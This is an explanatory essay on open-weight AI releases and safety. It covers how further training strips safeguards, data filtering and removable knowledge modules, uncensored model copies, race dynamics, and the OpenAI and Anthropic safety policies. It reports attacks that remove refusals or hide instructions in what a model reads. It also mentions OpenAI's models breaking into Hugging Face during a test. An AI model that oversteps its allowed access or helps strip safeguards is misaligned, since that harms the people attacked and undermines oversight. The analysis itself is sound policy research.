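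Further training can remove a safeguard even when nobody intends it to. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. It quickly stopped working when the model was trained further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard without noticing.

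The number of training steps in an attack is a poor guide to its cost. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took less than a day on two processors of a kind that can be rented. A determined attacker may find it harder to get suitable training text than to pay for the computing, though Casper and colleagues are unsure how much of an obstacle this would be.

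### Keeping knowledge out of the model

O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford tested whether a model that never learns dangerous material is harder to misuse. They trained several models of the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters each, from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using filtered text for some of them.

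The filter had two stages. A program first looked for terms associated with dangerous biology, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. A small language model then judged whether the remaining documents were really about the unwanted subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version removed every document the program flagged, about 8% of the main training text.

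To measure the effect, the team used a public multiple-choice test of biology facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% from guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, leaving 868. It also ran a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

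On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to biology. The team then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed, over about 10,000 steps. They resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training.

However, filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gave it. The team wrote 1,000 more questions and paired each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the abstracts.

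O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the dangerous text can also read it without a model's help. But knowing which paper to look for is a different skill from reading it. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models. If so, a model trained on filtered data would remain less useful to an attacker even with a search tool. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

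The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also much smaller than Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, about 46 times as many. And a test of facts does not measure whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

Filtering works better for some subjects than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science or engineering can produce a durable safeguard, while removing rude text or a narrow scientific topic does not. It is unclear how well filtering works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. When Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model lost only about a sixth of its gain in hacking, which fits this pattern.

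### Removable compartments

A developer that filters out virology also can't sell the model to vaccine researchers, and training a second model for them would be very expensive. The removable compartments that Amodei mentioned in July are meant to solve this problem.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio and Anthropic, describes the method, which adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time.

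To measure what remains, Roland and colleagues compare the model with an ordinary one trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to do equally well ÷ its full training

A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for subjects the developer keeps and 0 for those it deletes.

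In a small test on children's stories, the method scored 0.95 on the topics it kept, and filtering scored 0.96. On one deleted topic, the method scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. Both of these scores are well above 0, probably because a model that has learned the general patterns of stories can predict much of a story on an unfamiliar topic.

A larger test used 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering and needed a fifth of the training, because one model replaced five. When the team labelled only half of the training text by subject, deletion did much better than filtering, with a ratio for deleted subjects of 0.60 compared with 0.85. This matters because no developer can label trillions of words without mistakes.

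The modules also worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed knowledge more thoroughly in larger models. But the tests used a weak attack, which retrained each model on only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text or computing power could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant.

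Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company is not sure it will ever use the method in its products. If the method worked at full scale, it could change the incentives in the earlier model of a developer's safeguard effort. Like filtering, it would raise r, the share of protection that survives tampering. It would also lower k, the cost of safeguards, because one training run would give a developer both a full model to sell to vetted customers and a version without the dangerous modules to publish. The developer would then have to guard the full version's weights.

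### Altered models in circulation

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The company's rules ban models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either purpose. In early October Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for cyberattacks. Other models with similar descriptions were still available in November.

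Altered versions appear quickly. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, and by 11 November a Hugging Face user was advertising an "unrestricted" version. Removing refusals would not by itself teach the model the hacking material that Moonshot had left out of training, so leaving it out may still have limited the altered version even if the refusals were gone.

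The 6,500 figure is a count of uploads, not of users or crimes. Many of the models may be near copies, and some people want a model without refusals for harmless purposes such as writing violent fiction. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Still, refusals can block access to serious capabilities. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that without its safeguards it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

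The clearest evidence of harm comes from image models. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation and other sources, report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Offenders' preference for these models suggests that the filters and records of hosted services deter them.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

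Capabilities also spread when open-weight models catch up with the best hosted ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated the delay by finding the hosted model that each open-weight model matched and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November.

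Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar estimates for hacking and for general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with those on private tests, whose questions developers can't see.

| Estimate | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
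| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Various | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Various | 8 to 10 |

The estimates show no clear trend, because they use different tests and models. Public tests probably make the gap look too small, since developers can train their models to do well on them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a public test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. But Epoch AI, which combines several hacking tests, placed the same model six to seven months behind the leading hosted models.

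Safeguards did not catch up as quickly. AISI's testers reported that safeguards barely hindered their work with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. GLM-5.2 did appear better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting hijacking, a safeguard that its users want.

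### Would attackers have managed without the release?

Defenders of open weights reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm that people could not have done without it. That comparison should include hosted models too. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers still often get past hosted models' safeguards, so an open-weight model adds less risk than it would if hosted models were secure.

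The lag before another company publishes an equally capable model limits the marginal risk of a release, even though nobody can recall the weights. Suppose a company publishes a model that makes ten additional frauds possible each month, and another company would publish an equally capable one six months later anyway. The first release causes about 60 additional frauds, and the second causes none because fraudsters already have an equally capable model.

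Judging each release only by the risk it adds can hide a large total increase. If each of ten releases increases the number of people able to carry out an attack by 8%, every developer can call its own contribution small, but the number more than doubles (1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16). Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one, so a developer that measures only marginal risk may find less and less reason to add safeguards as the overall danger grows.

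Marginal risk is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done without the release. A Hugging Face copy of a model with its safeguards already removed adds little for a skilled criminal, who could remove them without help, but it adds more for people without those skills. Alan Woodward, a security specialist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that distributing such models widely is different from leaving criminals to make their own.

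### Attackers and defenders in hacking

According to Amodei, the July letter claims that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Z.AI made a related argument for GLM-5.3. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company wanted small security teams and open-source software developers to have advanced defensive tools, rather than leaving those tools to a few companies with hosted models.

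Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in after hosted models refused the work, which supports part of this argument. But the developers of hosted models could fix that by giving vetted defenders wider access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking. Registration may still exclude small teams, and it can take too long in an emergency.

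Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI considers this overstated. He says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face had engineers who could run a large model on short notice, so its success is weak evidence that a hospital could do the same.

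In an October 2026 study by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. This is evidence of what attackers could gain, but the study did not measure how often criminals use the model this way.

The lag between hosted and open-weight models can give defenders a head start like the one in Project Glasswing, if they get early access to the best hosted models. If equally capable weights appear five months after a hosted model, many vendors could write patches in time, since they usually take no more than 90 days to fix flaws that Project Zero reports. Users may take longer to install the patches, as many did before the Slammer worm spread.

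Z.AI waited only two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, which left little time to fix any flaws the model helped find. If its security partners had found a serious software flaw on the first day, the software's vendor would probably still have been working on the patch when the weights came out. Wide access is therefore most likely to favour defenders when they get the model months before attackers do, and a same-day release gives them no head start.

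### Attackers and defenders in biology

Amodei's main counterexample is biology. In his July reply on Anthropic's website, he worries that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines.

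Bengio and colleagues cite a study that gives this view some support. It suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Bengio and colleagues also list defences that don't depend on the model, such as DNA manufacturers screening orders for dangerous sequences and governments stockpiling medical supplies. There is little evidence on how well these would work against attackers who use AI.

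Amodei's argument is partly a forecast, and nobody has shown that an open-weight model has enabled a biological attack. The tests he wants before release could estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but not how quickly a vaccine would reach the public.

Amodei could be right about biology and the signatories about hacking, since vendors can patch software much faster than governments can vaccinate people. Data filtering has also worked best in biology, so a developer that plans to publish weights has a promising safeguard for the subject where problems are hardest to correct later.

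## Does one developer's release change what its rivals do?

A release can also affect developers who keep their own weights private. It could make them less careful, because a strong free model narrows their lead and gives them a reason to hurry. OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules that let the safeguards they require of themselves depend partly on what rivals do. So far, though, the best-documented changes after two prominent open-weight releases, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, added safeguards, and the companies gave reasons other than the releases.

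### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

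A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A small µ means the teams are closely matched, so a small cut in safety can decide the race.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more than letting an equally careful rival win. But the cut also makes the team's own victory more dangerous, which costs ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

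es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its capability margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ. It gains nothing by doing so if s(1 − e), the value to it of letting the leader win, is at least s − Δ. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/e, again capped at 1, without being overtaken.

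Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more enmity between them raise the risk, as one would expect. They were more surprised that the risk also rises when teams know more about where they stand. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks than a team that doesn't know.

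The pattern has exceptions. With five teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.4, the risk is 87% if every team knows every team's capability and 89% if each knows only its own. When µ is high and capabilities are private, adding teams can slightly lower the risk, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to win.

Rivals can learn how capable a developer is from its published weights, but they can learn nearly as much from a hosted model's test scores. Publishing weights probably has a larger effect by giving weaker teams a capable model to start from, which shrinks the leader's margin, Δ. At e = 1, a leader whose margin falls from 0.8 to 0.4 would cut its safety level from 0.8 to 0.4. This extends the original model, in which no team can change another's capability.

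Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements to the model, such as uncertain information, different levels of enmity between teams and a race that unfolds over time. Today's developers also differ from the teams in the model in ways that could make them more careful. They release new AI models every few months, and customers can leave after an unsafe release. Some safety work also makes a product better, since businesses want a support chatbot that strangers can't hijack. The race model is useful for seeing the direction of competition's effect on safety, but not its size.

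### Openness and the option to wait

Four years later, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considered what would happen if developers freely shared their source code and methods. Developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be close to the leader.

Bostrom thought this would take away two options that a developer with a comfortable lead has. The first is to pause. If a method of controlling an advanced system took six months to build and test after the rest of the system was ready, a developer that waited might lose its lead to a less careful one. The second is to accept a safeguard that makes its system much worse, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. More competitors would also make it more likely that at least one would go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to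 agree not to.

He still expected openness to have mostly good short-term effects, and thought it would reduce the chance that a small group captured all the benefits of AI. He favoured openness about safety methods and goals, and wanted outsiders to be able to contribute to a project's safety work. But he doubted that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, partly because systems built from shared code might have the same flaw.

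Bostrom was writing about code and ideas, not weights. Weights contain the results of a developer's spending on computing and data, which shared code does not, but they reveal less about how to build the next model. Publishing them should therefore help companies trying to match an existing model more than those trying to overtake the leader. Bostrom was also mainly concerned with the last stage before AI far surpasses people, and he called his analysis preliminary.

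A developer considering a voluntary pause would have to expect rivals to take advantage, as Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) did when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't practically enforce this, so it switched both off worldwide. The next day Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 and cited the order as evidence that customers can't rely on American models. Z.AI's shares rose 33%. It must have had the model nearly ready, so the shutdown probably didn't cause the launch.

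### How a rival's release can lower the bar

A developer that hosts its model and judges safeguards by marginal risk has a reason to relax them when a rival publishes a dangerous model. Suppose the developer's filters prevent 100 attacks a year. A rival then publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and 90 of the attackers could use that one instead. The filters now prevent only 10 attacks a year but cost as much as before. In the earlier model of safeguard effort, H would fall from 100 to 10, and the developer's chosen effort would fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

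That calculation assumes the developer bears a share of only the extra harm its model makes possible. In practice, journalists, customers and courts are likely to ask which model an attacker used, not whether another would have worked. A developer that expects blame for all 100 attacks has as much reason to keep its filters as it had before the rival's release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a clause based on marginal risk. The framework covers AI abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the version of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards in an area if another developer releases a model that is dangerous in that area without comparable safeguards. It must meet these conditions:

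- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

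The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it would barely constrain OpenAI if the rival's model had open weights, because almost any working filter on a hosted service would be more protective than safeguards that users can remove. The condition on overall risk matters more. Many people who could misuse a chatbot can't run a very large model themselves, so removing a hosted model's safeguards could add real risk even after a rival had published its weights. But OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met.

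Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. Its internal safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework requires OpenAI to acknowledge publicly when it lowers its requirements, but if the group found existing safeguards sufficient partly because of that baseline, OpenAI would not be lowering any requirement and would not have to acknowledge it.

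### Anthropic's conditional commitments

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this with a less firm commitment on 24 February 2026, although the earlier policy already allowed it to revise commitments that rivals did not share.

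Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

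The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to take alone. For models that could help people with basic training make known biological weapons, the company promises to maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and security. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry guard against theft by the most capable states, but itself promises only to pursue ambitious security research.

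If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must publish more of its reasoning. It must compare its models and protections with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that helps choose the board) must all approve it.

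Rivals' actions can raise or lower Anthropic's obligations. An appendix to the policy sets out three cases, two of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
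| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A single open-weight release could void both of Anthropic's promises to delay. If another company published the weights of a highly capable model, Anthropic would no longer have a clear lead. Because anyone could alter that model, its publisher would also struggle to argue that it had contained the risk, and not all competitors would then have strong protections. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but the appendix would not oblige it to.

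It is not clear whether either company has relied on these provisions to relax a safeguard. Anthropic made a marginal-risk argument in June, when it objected to the government's order. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said the capability behind the restriction was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But Anthropic was opposing a limit on who could use its models, not asking for weaker safeguards, and GPT-5.5 was also a hosted model.

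Google DeepMind and Meta have their own safety frameworks, so the two policies are not a common rule for the industry. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, which the company updated in April 2026.

### After DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. About a week later Sam Altman praised the model and said that OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward, which is evidence that OpenAI felt pressure. OpenAI launched a new model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but this is not evidence that it hurried, because it had announced in December that the model would come out around the end of January.

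Altman also said within days of R1's release that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, and in August the company released the weights of gpt-oss. If R1 contributed to that decision, its effects on OpenAI's safety practices were mixed. OpenAI gave up control of the weights, but the planned release also led it to run the most thorough tampering evaluation of any developer that year.

OpenAI introduced its clause on rivals less than three months after DeepSeek released R1. The timing would fit a reaction to DeepSeek, but OpenAI did not mention the company in its stated reasons for revising the framework. It did cite a growing number of developers and "continual frontier AI proliferation" as reasons to share its safety work and promote stronger protection.

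Over the rest of 2025, the leading developers of hosted models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, adopted stronger security, controls on use and real-time monitoring as a precaution against biological weapons, according to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Developers also reported that attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads succeeded slightly less often, although attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

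This counts against the idea that a strong open-weight release quickly makes rivals abandon their safeguards, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The companies' models were becoming more dangerous, which gave them a reason to add protection, and they might have added more or tested for longer if R1 had not appeared.

### After Kimi K3

The first public reactions to Kimi K3 in July 2026 were mostly about government policy. OpenAI and Google had not signed the July letter on open weights when it appeared on a Friday, but did so over the weekend. Axios reports that Amodei, replying to the letter, called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. He acknowledged that banning Chinese open-weight models would shield Anthropic from competition, but said this had never been his goal. The White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's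 Fable to build K3, so Anthropic had a commercial grievance as well as a safety argument.

None of this shows a change in safety practice. The clearest change came on 18 August, about a month after Moonshot announced K3, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring, alignment research and security for its research systems. The company cited its models' break-in at Hugging Face during a test and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its framework. The April 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

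*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards for release.

OpenAI accepted a 20% overhead for monitoring just after a cheap rival had unsettled the industry. This is a modest version of the kind of safeguard that Bostrom expected close competition to rule out. But K3 was well behind the best American hosted models in the British and American government hacking tests, so OpenAI still had a lead in the area where it was adding protection. The race model also predicts that a leader with a comfortable margin can be careful. A harder test would come if an open-weight model matched the best hosted ones at hacking and OpenAI then had to decide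 whether to keep the monitoring.

K3 probably didn't cause the new safeguards either. OpenAI had a simpler reason to add them. The Hugging Face break-in, an accident involving its own models, had embarrassed it publicly and exposed specific weaknesses in its controls.

OpenAI seems to doubt that developers can slow down one at a time. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls for "collective action among frontier labs" together with government measures that change incentives and help monitor what companies do. It also describes the present as a brief window in which defenders can fix weaknesses before offensive hacking abilities become widely available. A company with a lead has an interest in rules that slow its competitors, but OpenAI would also be expected to call for collective action if Bostrom was right about what a developer loses by pausing alone.

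### Safety methods that cross over

Open-weight releases could also make hosted models safer by giving researchers models to experiment on. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues repeat the claim that hosted developers often adopt methods from this research, and add that improvements in hosted models often inform open research. They give no example of a hosted developer adopting such a method, so it is hard to tell which safeguards have improved this way.

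OpenAI's testing rules come close to an example of one developer's release changing a rival's practices. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI is supposed to measure dangerous abilities, even in hosted models, on a version that almost never refuses. The results then reflect what an attacker could do after getting past the refusals. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the test should also include fine-tuning. Research on open-weight models had shown how easily people can remove refusals, which is a good reason to test this way. But OpenAI could have arrived at the same rule without that research, because users also get past hosted models' refusals with cleverly worded requests.

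Data filtering is another partial example. EleutherAI and its British partners tested it with open-weight models in mind, and Anthropic and AE Studio used it as the baseline to beat when they developed their removable compartments. Anthropic, a hosted developer, was therefore working on the same problem as open-weight researchers, though it had not yet applied this work to its products.

Open-weight developers can copy fewer safeguards from developers of hosted models, because much of the protection that the three leading companies added in 2025 works only on a hosted service.
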